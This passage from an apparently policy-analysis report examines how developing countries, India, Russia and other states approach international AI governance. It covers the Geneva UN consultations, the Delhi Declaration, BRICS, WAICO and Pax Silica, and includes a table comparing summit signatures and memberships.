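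Ministers from several developing countries have warned about AI's risks. Namibia's information minister, Emma Theofelus, told the Geneva meeting that biased AI systems and AI-assisted violence against women threatened her country's progress on equality. Pakistan's minister said that lost jobs, biased systems and the extraction of data would most hurt the people least able to absorb the damage. Mali's minister called AI both a historic opportunity and a "systemic risk".

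Researchers and campaigners take the objection further. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, reject the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself, and point out that the Geneva agenda placed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. They argue that this order obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and leaves little room to ask whether AI works in development projects at all.

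Aneja and Gupta also criticise governments, some of which promote AI despite the social and environmental harm it causes, or use it in harmful ways. They note that the Geneva discussions largely left out domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war. A government can benefit from surveillance tools that put its citizens at risk, so an official and a campaigner in the same country can have good reasons to rank safety differently. This may help to explain the split in the consultations.

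Before the Geneva meeting, two coalitions of civil society groups from the Global South made a more sweeping complaint. They wrote in a joint statement that AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". CIPESA (2026), a Ugandan organisation that has studied AI governance in 14 African countries, published the statement. The coalitions are mainly worried about who owns AI and who is exploited by it, while many delegates at Bletchley were worried about losing control of it. A vote for "safety" in the UN consultations could therefore reflect either concern.

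Some Africans work on the technical side of AI safety. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* summarises a roundtable whose organiser appears to be affiliated with AI Safety South Africa and to be building local capacity for safety research and model evaluation. The participants were frustrated by the gap between global AI development and African participation. They wanted safety expertise so that they would not have to depend on foreigners for it, which is also why ministers want data centres.

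Capacity and safety are therefore less opposed than the ranking suggests. A regulator needs trained staff to question a supplier's claims, and a hospital needs someone who can tell when a diagnostic system has started to fail. According to UN ODET, the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting recorded agreement that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". But opening a data centre brings a minister more publicity than funding a good testing team, so governments left to themselves will probably favour data centres.

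Some protective measures are cheap. Aneja and Gupta want the UN to help governments and civil society groups use procurement standards, incident reports and disclosure requirements for models. A ministry can refuse to buy any AI product whose maker won't explain how it was tested, even if the country has no AI industry of its own. But if the ministry is a small buyer, the company may prefer to lose the sale.

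### India and the Delhi Declaration

India chose the theme of impact for its February 2026 summit because much of the world wants to use AI but fears being shut out. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes that fear to economic barriers, regulatory barriers and systems that do not suit local needs. India presented the event as the first major AI summit in the Global South, under the slogan "people, planet, and progress". At the leaders' session, many speakers called for cooperation to keep AI from concentrating wealth and power, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026).

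The first summit had been a closed meeting, but India admitted 300,000 people to this one. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and information technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Brookings researchers who took part thought it was more a trade show than a policy conference.

The theme also suited India's AI strategy. India wants to add AI to its digital public infrastructure, shared systems such as those for identity and payments, so that it can deliver public services in the country's 22 official languages. It is not trying to build every layer of the AI stack by itself. At a summit about using AI, India could show other developing countries something it already did well and that they might be able to copy, whereas a summit about frontier models would have put American companies and British testers at the centre.

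The main diplomatic result of India's AI summit was the Delhi Declaration, which about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed. The signatories agreed that wide adoption of AI had "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development". They also wrote that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most out of the technology. That sentence presents safety as a condition for adoption and names no particular danger. The Bletchley declaration, by contrast, recognised both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control.

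The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. It does not require governments to test models, or companies to report accidents or delay releases. The lack of such requirements probably explains its wide support. All the G7 countries, China and the European Union signed it. The United States had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier, and would not have signed a declaration that required testing or created a new international body. Brookings suggests that the US endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, though it may equally show that India had asked for very little.

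The Delhi summit still included work on AI safety. Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report*, and researchers discussed how to test models that had become too capable for the existing benchmarks. The OECD held a session on the reports that developers file under the G7's Hiroshima process. Specialists could continue this work on the margins of the summit, but the leaders had no decision to make about it.

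India uses both American and Chinese arguments. Its minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the Geneva meeting that the UN was the world's foremost platform for forging global consensus. Chinese officials say much the same, and Kratsios would disagree. But Singh also described India's AI guidelines as "inclusive growth for everyone without stifling innovation", a phrase that would fit in an American speech. He listed human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of AI governance, and said that the Global South could not participate meaningfully until the capacity gaps closed.

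India's choice of partners is just as broad. It let the Trump administration use the Delhi summit to launch programmes for exporting American AI, and it belongs, with China, to the capacity-building network that Senegal spoke for in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues note that France also invited India to the G7 summit in June 2026. These ties give India access to American technology while allowing it to keep its claim to speak for developing countries.

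India can bargain with foreign companies over access to a market of more than a billion people, and it has many engineers. Malawi has neither advantage. A voluntary declaration may suit a country that can negotiate its own terms with suppliers, but a smaller one might do better with binding promises of access or finance, which the Delhi summit did not provide.

### Africa and Latin America

African governments want to combine their markets and get outside finance. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said that 49 African countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, adopted an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in 2025. She told the Geneva meeting that companies could hardly expand across borders when "every market has a different rulebook", and that Africa should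 look for solutions within the continent. Rwanda thus sees common rules as a way to help African companies grow, while Malawi's minister spoke of the burden of standards set elsewhere.

Rwanda works closely with large foreign companies too. In July 2026 President Paul Kagame helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues report that its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Those companies can pay for cables and data centres, but they will also sell the services that run on them. Aneja and Gupta want people to examine this kind of interest.

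Zimbabwe launched a national AI strategy in March 2026, and at the Geneva meeting its minister asked for a global capacity-building fund, mutual recognition of countries' ethics standards, and a pledge that their AI systems would work together by default. Under mutual recognition, a company that met one country's standard would not have to show compliance again in another, which would save money for small companies and small regulators. But a system approved by the most careless regulator could then enter every participating market.

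An African "AI factory" initiative takes a more practical approach to dependence. It develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Local pricing matters because a hospital that pays for computing in dollars faces a higher bill whenever its currency falls.

China also makes its case directly to African readers. Botswana's government newspaper, the Daily News, printed *Xi Calls For Equitable Global AI Governance* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua on Xi's speech in Shanghai, including his offer of training places.

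Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, Chatham House reports. These projects make Brazil a research partner to other developing countries rather than a country waiting for technology from the North. Brazilian scientists gain partners and data, and the partners gain experience they would not get by buying a finished product. Joint research cannot replace large amounts of computing power, however, and Brazil also takes part in the network that is seeking a global fund.

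Chile presents itself as a supplier. Its science minister told the Geneva meeting that the country had critical minerals, 95% connectivity and an electricity grid that was 65% renewable, and called it "a reliable partner". She proposed an international network of sandboxes with common rules, where companies could try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. She also wanted governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge". Chile had joined the American-led Pax Silica the month before, and her emphasis on supply and experiment fits that choice.

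Costa Rica made the most practical safety proposal, which was for willing countries to reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. They would agree on the meaning of basic terms, classify risks in comparable ways, keep consistent documents, report incidents in a form other countries could use, and test models in several languages. The proposal has a chance, perhaps because the work is technical and dull. If an AI agent broke into a ministry's computers in one country, a shared reporting format would let other countries quickly check whether the same thing had happened to them. Tests in several languages would help find failures that English tests miss.

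### Southeast Asia and the Gulf states

Indonesia wants "interoperability, not uniformity", and Hafid told the Geneva meeting that a single set of rules for every country would be neither realistic nor fair. She asked for access to cloud services and computing power, help with AI in local languages and a voluntary way to finance both. Her government is preparing presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics.

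Indonesia is willing to regulate technology companies when it has the means. In March 2025 it issued a regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk digital platforms. Hafid said platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in the five months before her speech. "Capacity before compliance" is therefore an argument about when AI rules should come and where they should come from, not an argument against regulating the industry.

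Singapore concentrates on testing and safety research. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the meeting that much about AI risks was still unknown. Singapore works with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on a common method for testing generative AI. It also hosted a meeting at which scientists from universities, companies and civic groups wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

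Teo did not ask anyone for technology or money. Singapore is rich and has capable regulators, so it can gain influence by supplying methods that others adopt. It also has a practical interest in common tests, because a small country that trades widely would lose business if American, Chinese and European regulators each demanded different proof that a system was safe.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which both countries belong, has so far found it easier to agree on trade and guidance than on strict AI law. Its Digital Economy Framework Agreement is meant to give the 11 members common rules for digital trade and cross-border data transfers. ASEAN has also expanded a guide on generative AI that Singapore began. Thailand, which chaired the meeting that delivered the guide, invited all UN members to use the country as a test site for AI governance, and its minister called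 Thailand "the common ground" between competing powers. Ten days later, the Thai prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO.

The Gulf states have money and energy, so they need a global fund less. They try to gain influence as hosts, sponsors and organisers. Majed Al Mesmar, an Emirati regulator, co-chaired a governance meeting in Geneva in July 2025 with Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) say in their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* that the event and the surrounding summit drew participants from around 170 countries. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the capacity-building network later that year.

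Bahrain has gone further than its neighbours on binding rules. Its telecommunications minister told the 2026 meeting that Bahrain was leading exploratory work on a possible global treaty about AI risks with the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization. The work is at a very early stage and is meant to prepare a study, and the minister said that any initiative would respect national policy priorities. Even so, a treaty would go against what Washington wants, and Bahrain had signed the American statement against strict regulation less than two weeks earlier. Bahrain has also moved about 85% of its government's computing to the cloud and hosts an Amazon data centre region. It risks little by exploring a treaty, and would probably drop the idea before giving up those services.

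### Where these governments disagree

Uruguay spoke in Geneva for the Group of 77 (2026) and China, but the countries it spoke for have very different interests. The technology transfer they demand would help Uganda, which lacks computing power, but would do little for Singapore, whose main contribution is knowledge about how AI systems fail. Technology and safety knowledge are each less useful without the other, because a country that receives chips and models without testing skills may put unsafe systems into use, and a test method published in Singapore is of little value to a ministry with no engineers to run it. Money for staff would help with both, but it is harder to put into a slogan than chips or a fund.

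Governments disagree more sharply about who should control data. Mali's minister said countries of the Global South must have a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse their own data, and called this a matter of dignity. Pakistan's minister described data as a national asset held in trust for the people. Singapore wants common rules so that data can cross borders. Tight national control could help a poor country bargain with foreign companies over information that those companies now take for little or nothing. But if countries that share a language each keep their data to themselves, none of them may have enough to train a good model in it.

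Developing countries also differ on international rules. Mali asked for a global framework with clear rules, and Somalia's minister said that no country or regional bloc could govern AI effectively on its own. Indonesia put more weight on national differences. Weak states have more reason to want a common rule because they cannot make a large company obey a national one. Indonesia's regulation on children's accounts suggests that it can, so it has more to lose if an international standard replaces its own.

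The last dispute is over who should judge the dangers of AI. When governments created the UN's scientific panel, many developing countries stressed that states should shape it. CSIS contrasts this with the Western preference for a process led by independent experts, and warns that undemocratic governments could influence the result. The worry is reasonable, since a government that uses AI to watch its citizens has a motive to keep scientists from examining the practice. But a panel chosen without regard to region could also miss a lot, such as how a model behaves in Chichewa or Dhivehi, or what happens when a clinic that relies on it loses power.

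## Russia

Russian officials say that Western governments use AI diplomacy to protect their own lead. The Russian government wants states to discuss AI among themselves and decide by consensus, with no international body above national governments. It also wants access to foreign technology and markets, much of which it lost to sanctions after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Statements at the Security Council

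In July 2023 Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on AI. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the subject belonged there and called a general link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat far-fetched" (*Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy at UNSC*). He read out a chatbot's answer and said that it supported his view, although it listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats. His more serious argument was that experts first had to establish the nature and scale of the risks, which might take more than a year, and that specialised UN groups had already started.

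Polyanskiy said the main danger came from the Western pioneers of AI, not from the technology. He accused American intelligence services of spying on users and manipulating what social media companies let people see. He also complained that rich countries and a few large platforms took most of the gains from digital technology. He thought states should write the rules for AI, and a company's self-regulation should comply with the law of the country where it operates. Russia opposed "supra-national oversight bodies" and any attempt by one state to apply its rules in another.

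Russia kept to this position at later meetings. In December 2024 it warned the Security Council against "West-Led Rules, Norms", in the words of the headline of the United Nations' summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. By September 2025 Polyanskiy took the danger more seriously. According to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*, he said that a race to develop a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" could threaten humanity's existence, as the arms race had. He still thought it was too early for the Council to take up AI. Russia is well behind in that race, so it would lose less than the leaders if everyone slowed down.

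On 23 September 2026, Alexander Repkin, the deputy Russian representative, warned that the Council's Western members would try to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He said Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats for the Council to hear the Global South properly. He wanted AI-assisted cyberattacks discussed in the UN's permanent forum on information security and autonomous weapons in an expert group in Geneva. He also said it was counterproductive to see AI only as a source of risk.

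Repkin said that Russia did not object in principle to multilateral talks on AI, including its military uses, as long as the talks were inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. He called human control the main way to reduce the risks, but said that each state should decide what form it takes.

The other large powers took different positions at the same meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), from China's state news agency, reports that the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. According to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), the United States opposed a global regulator and preferred to share good practice, while China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. Russia's position on international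 oversight was therefore closer to Washington's than to Beijing's.

Russia did not endorse the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits, though Ukraine endorsed the first. The Netherlands also did not invite Russia to a 2023 summit in The Hague on military AI. Repkin described such military summits as closed-door meetings to which Western governments do not invite most developing countries. His account makes Russia's own isolation part of a broader complaint on behalf of those countries. The complaint fits the early military summits better than the Delhi summit, which had wide support among developing countries.

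### Foreign values and the national strategy

Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "ruler of the world". He approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, and state-backed companies, universities and research institutes joined the work, according to *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*, a favourable article by the Russian news agency Regnum.

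In November 2023 Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and he called a foreign monopoly over AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. He returned to the subject on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of Sber, a state-controlled bank that builds many of Russia's models. In remarks collected in TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing. He asked researchers to digitise archives and other reliable data for training Russian models, and said that the "sovereignty of our thinking" depended on it.

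Models pick up assumptions from their training text, much of which is in English, so Putin has a point about bias. His remedy would still produce biased models. If the Russian state influences which archives count as reliable, those models will reproduce its preferred view of history.

Putin also fears that a foreign supplier could disable technology Russia depends on. He told the conference that the country must not again face a situation in which someone presses a "button" and everything stops working. Regnum connects this fear with foreign software companies leaving the Russian market. Putin thought it equally dangerous that foreign suppliers might secretly use their software for their own ends. These worries explain why he wants Russia to set the safety, quality and behaviour requirements for its own models. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)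 quotes him making this demand twice.

Putin proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and adding an action plan. He said specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. He also warned that employees were using foreign chatbots without permission and might expose personal data and trade secrets, and that an AI system with unrestricted access to data could multiply people's mistakes or malicious intentions. He nevertheless argued against excessive bans, which he considered unworkable. The dangers he described come mostly from hostile or careless people, and he called AI a "powerful instrument in human hands". He did not discuss models that resist their operators in these remarks.

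### Sanctions and the shortage of compute

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the main chipmakers stopped supplying it. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, were the hardest equipment to replace. According to the UN scientific panel, all countries outside the United States and China, including Russia, together have only a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Reuters noted in December 2024 that Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil, on an index of AI development by the British company Tortoise Media.

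Russian leaders describe the country's position in AI more favourably. Putin told business leaders in Shenzhen that Russian language models were among the best in the world, according to Sputnik's *Putin’s Key Statements at the APEC Business Summit* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko makes the more modest claim that Russia is one of the few countries with large language models of its own.

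Putin was more cautious in Moscow eight days later. He said that the most advanced models were increasingly expensive and required giant computing centres, that their commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed", and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He also said that owning the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, which reversed much of what he had told the schoolchildren in 2017. The new view suits a country that cannot afford to compete at the frontier, though many people outside Russia also doubt that the spending will pay off.

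Some in the Russian industry think the government should go further. NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) reports that Natalya Kaspersky, head of the software group InfoWatch, said a law to support AI would not help Russia catch up with the United States and China. She thought the law focused too much on large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies use to build other products. She wanted support for practical applications and more demand for them from the state and business. In November Putin called for investment to shift towards ready-made applications, but he also promised to keep developing Russian foundation models.

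Russia's one clear strength is electricity. Putin asked for large and small nuclear plants to support AI, and for companies and the state to build data centres near existing power stations. More power would help Russia run the chips it has but would not get it more chips.

This weakness helps explain Russia's choice of forums. Russia has little influence at a summit of frontier developers because it has no model that others urgently need to test and controls no critical part of the chip supply chain. In a UN meeting, its vote counts as much as the American one, and it can block a text alone if the meeting decides by consensus. Russia would also gain if states accepted Repkin's demand for "non-discriminatory" access to AI technology. He made it mainly on behalf of the Global South, but a rule for all states would also help Russia, which is under sanctions.

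China is the obvious partner because it has leading models and has not joined the Western sanctions. At the end of 2024 Putin told his government and Sber to build AI cooperation with China. But China also has trouble obtaining advanced chips, and a foreign supplier could still cut off Russian companies that came to rely on Chinese models or data centres.

### The AI alliance, BRICS and WAICO

Putin announced the AI Alliance Network in December 2024. It brings together national AI associations and development institutions from Russia, the rest of the BRICS group of emerging economies, and other interested countries. The alliance is meant to support joint research and discussion of regulation, and to help members sell AI products in one another's markets. Because its members are associations and institutions, it can help them make contacts and sign contracts, but it cannot commit governments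 to safety rules.

BRICS leaders adopted a *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship. They called for a UN-centred global effort to reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, especially in the Global South. They wanted developing countries to have fair access to AI and help in using it. They also wanted each state to remain free to regulate AI under its own laws, and called for protection against excessive data collection and fair payment to people whose work AI developers use.

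The statement is not binding, and members can emphasise different parts of it. Russia stresses each state's freedom to make its own laws, which matches what Polyanskiy told the Security Council two years earlier. Brazil stresses access and science. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) reports that when Brazil joined WAICO, China's new organisation, Brazilian ministries said it would narrow gaps in access to AI. They also said it would let members coordinate strategy and do joint research, including on open-source systems. India wants investment and a leading role among developing countries.

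Russia needs BRICS more than Brazil and India do, because sanctions have closed many of its other options. Brazil and India can buy American technology and attend Western-led summits, and BRICS gives them one more set of partners. Russia therefore has less reason than they do to worry if BRICS becomes a rival to Western groupings.

Russia was a founding member of WAICO in July 2026, and its digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, signed in Shanghai. In RIA Novosti's *Россия вошла в число стран-учредителей Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), Grigorenko gives Russia's reasons for joining. He hoped that membership would help Russia promote its AI products and skills in foreign markets, and said that Russia wanted transparent rules for "extraterritorial technologies". He did not define the term, but it probably refers to services that foreign companies provide across borders. Russian developers that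 want to sell in Africa or Central Asia could benefit from WAICO's work on common standards, but they would have to compete there with larger Chinese companies.

Only some BRICS members are founding signatories of WAICO. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia among the signatories, but not India, Egypt, Iran or the United Arab Emirates. India's absence matters most because it has the strongest claim of any BRICS member to speak for developing countries without Chinese or Russian leadership.

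### The November 2026 meetings in Shenzhen

Putin used the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November mainly to offer countries in the region Russia's digital and AI skills, on terms that he said would guarantee their sovereignty and the safety of their data (Prime, *Россия готова делиться с АТР компетенциями в сфере цифровых решений и ИИ*, 2026). The day before he addressed the leaders, he told the business summit that "former hegemons" were trying to contain countries that were making progress. He gave no sum or timetable in these reports. By his own reasoning, a country that adopted a Russian model would also adopt the values in the data behind it.

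Russia supported the final declaration of the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to Yeni Şafak's *Putin says APEC must set 'unifying tone' amid 'fragmentation' of global economy*. A week later, Putin told a conference in Moscow that broad international cooperation on using AI, including in social services, had been a focus of the summit. His remark, quoted in Prime's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026), is about the use of AI, not its dangers.

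Putin, Xi and Trump met for about an hour and a half on 19 November, in the first three-way meeting of the Russian, Chinese and American leaders. LB.ua's *Путін Сі та Трамп ухвалили спільну декларацію за підсумками зустрічі* (2026) notes that Chinese state media had listed AI among the expected topics. The joint declaration covers UN reform, energy supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), a Greek report that reproduces the text, points out that the declaration leaves out AI. The leaders may have discussed AI without agreeing on anything they wanted to publish.

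They did promise talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention human control of nuclear weapons, but the talks could cover it. Biden and Xi reached an understanding on the subject in 2024, without Russia.

### A fairer order or a way to block rules

Russia's complaint about representation is justified, since developing countries have had little part in writing AI rules. Russia has also supported some practical work. In early September 2026, the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons adopted by consensus a report with a working definition of such weapons and ways to keep them under human control. Repkin praised the report and listed several of these measures, including limits on the types of target and on where and how long a system operates, and the ability to intervene and switch it off. Russia's acceptance of the report suggests that obstruction is not its only aim.

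Fairness to the Global South does not require consensus, because developing countries have a majority at the UN and could win a vote. Under consensus, Russia can block them. Russia voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, though large majorities supported them. It also opposes any international body that could check whether states keep their promises. If each government decides for itself what human control means, other states cannot easily show that a government has failed to provide it.

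Russia reportedly uses autonomous weapons in Ukraine, so it has a clear military interest in making its own decisions about them. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed horror at reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three people there in August, according to The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ*. He called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

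The two readings are compatible, since Russia can want both a larger role for countries outside the West and a veto over any rule. Where these aims conflict, it has favoured the veto. None of the AI groupings it has joined or built requires it to limit or test a system, and the national ethics code that Polyanskiy presented in 2023 as Russia's contribution to AI governance is not legally binding. Russia could show that it wants more than a veto by accepting outside checks on its own AI systems. If it really feared the race that Polyanskiy described, it would want other states to accept such checks too.

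## Whom safety diplomacy serves: the evidence of invitations, signatures and votes

Critics accuse every major power of using AI diplomacy for its own ends, whether to weaken American leadership, slow China down or protect European companies. These accusations could all be partly true, since a host can benefit from a meeting that also helps its guests.

Attendance lists and votes show whom a sponsor invited, whom it left out and who was willing to sign, though not why. If a forum served only its sponsor, mostly allies and dependants would sign its texts and rivals would stay away.

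### Invitations

Britain invited China but not Russia to Bletchley. A year later, in November 2024, the Biden administration hosted the first gathering of the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. This meeting was smaller and more technical, and the United States left China out. The network's members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

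There were two practical reasons for leaving China out of the network. The better one is that testers who compare ways of finding dangerous abilities in a model may also reveal how to bring those abilities out, although they can discuss general testing methods without revealing the most sensitive results. The other is that China had not yet settled on an institute to represent it. This reason is weak, since Australia joined a year before it announced an institute of its own.

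Chinese experts who already thought that safety talks were a form of containment could now point to a safety meeting that excluded their country. The evidence that the exclusion changed Chinese policy is weaker, because although China launched its own network of institutes three months later, Chinese scientists had wanted one since the Bletchley summit.

Beijing still objects to American-led groups on the same grounds. After ten members of Pax Silica signed a new declaration in November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning spoke against "forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

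An invitation does not guarantee a government's loyalty either. France included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. A month later, Brazil and Kenya became founding members of WAICO.

### Who signed what

The table compares 15 states and the EU. The summit columns follow the signatory lists that the British, Australian and Canadian governments published. The Seoul summit produced two texts, one for leaders and one for ministers. Pax Silica membership is as of June 2026 and WAICO membership as of early August. In the last column, "not opposed" means a state voted for the members of the UN scientific panel or did not vote.

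| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | WAICO | Pax Silica | UN panel vote, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Both texts | No | No | Yes | Against |
| Britain | Yes | Both texts | No | No | Yes | Not opposed |
| Canada | Yes | Both texts | Yes | No | No | Not opposed |
| France | Yes | Both texts | Yes | No | Only through the EU | Not opposed |
| Japan | Yes | Both texts | Yes | No | Yes | Not opposed |
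| South Korea | Yes | Both texts | Yes | No | Yes | Not opposed |
| Singapore | Yes | Both texts | Yes | No | Yes | Not opposed |
| India | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | No | Yes | Not opposed |
| Ukraine | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | No | No | Abstained |
| Indonesia | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | Yes | No | Not opposed |
| Kenya | Yes | Ministers' text | Yes | Yes | No | Not opposed |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not opposed |
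| Kazakhstan | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not opposed |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | For |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes | No | For |
| European Union | Yes | Both texts | Yes | No | Yes | Not a UN member |

The table omits the Delhi Declaration because the United States, China and the EU all endorsed it, so it does little to distinguish the main powers. The usual total of about 90 endorsements includes international organisations as well as states.

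Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the EU signed a text at every summit in the table and also joined Pax Silica. Indonesia and Kenya signed at the same summits but joined WAICO. No country signed at every summit and joined both groupings. Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both, and it signed nothing at Bletchley or Seoul. It was not invited to Bletchley, so the "no" in the table does not mean it refused to sign there.

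The United States and China have each endorsed three of the four summit declarations, counting Delhi. The United States refused the Paris text, and China did not sign at Seoul. Both signed at Bletchley, hosted by Britain, an American ally, and at Delhi, hosted by India, which cooperates with both. Neither government, then, stays away from a text simply because its rival supports it.

Britain made the same choice as the United States, its main ally, on every declaration and grouping in the table. Japan and South Korea are also American allies, but they signed the Paris text that the United States refused to sign. Russia has endorsed none of the declarations and joined only the grouping that China sponsors.

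### The members of WAICO and Pax Silica

WAICO's 29 founding members include China. SESEC lists 13 in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America and two in Europe.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, and diplomats in China signed for the other six.

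Critics have described WAICO as having no Western members and few African ones. The first claim is right if "Western" means belonging to the EU, NATO or the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), since none of their members has joined. WAICO's European members are Belarus and two official candidates for EU membership, Serbia and Georgia.

The second half is wrong, because 13 of the 37 members are African, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Most African countries, including Nigeria, Egypt and Rwanda, have not signed. But Pax Silica had no African members in June 2026, so an African government that wanted to join one of the two groupings had an obvious choice.

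SESEC also reports a Chinese exchange centre's estimate that WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's land and people. China alone has about 1.4 billion people, so the estimate reflects China's size more than the organisation's appeal.

Pax Silica is smaller and richer. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, the first seven signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Tanner and colleagues count 24 after the June summit. Their ten newcomers, together with the names in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), give the full membership:

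- in the Americas, the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama;
- in Europe, Britain, the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan has endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement. Taiwan's chip factories make it important to any supply-chain group, but it is not a UN member and cannot take a seat in the Global Dialogue.

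The two groupings have divided both Southeast Asia and Latin America. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have joined WAICO, Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, and Thailand has joined neither. In Latin America, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela are in WAICO, while Argentina and Chile are in Pax Silica. Some countries' choices follow older loyalties. Cuba and Venezuela were unlikely to join an American supply-chain pact, and Japan was unlikely to join a Chinese organisation.

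### Kazakhstan in both groupings

Hedging means joining rival groupings at once to avoid depending on either. Kazakhstan is the clearest example because the same official, AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev, signed agreements with both. He signed the Pax Silica declaration and the June statement on AI opportunity in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists him among those who signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July.

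Kazakhstan has reasons to want both. It borders China and Russia and has long tried to keep useful relations with every large power, which its government calls a multi-vector foreign policy. Pax Silica could bring investment in Kazakhstan's minerals and power supply. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so the uranium gives Kazakhstan something to offer even though it does not make advanced chips. It wants different benefits from China. Caixin Global reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China.

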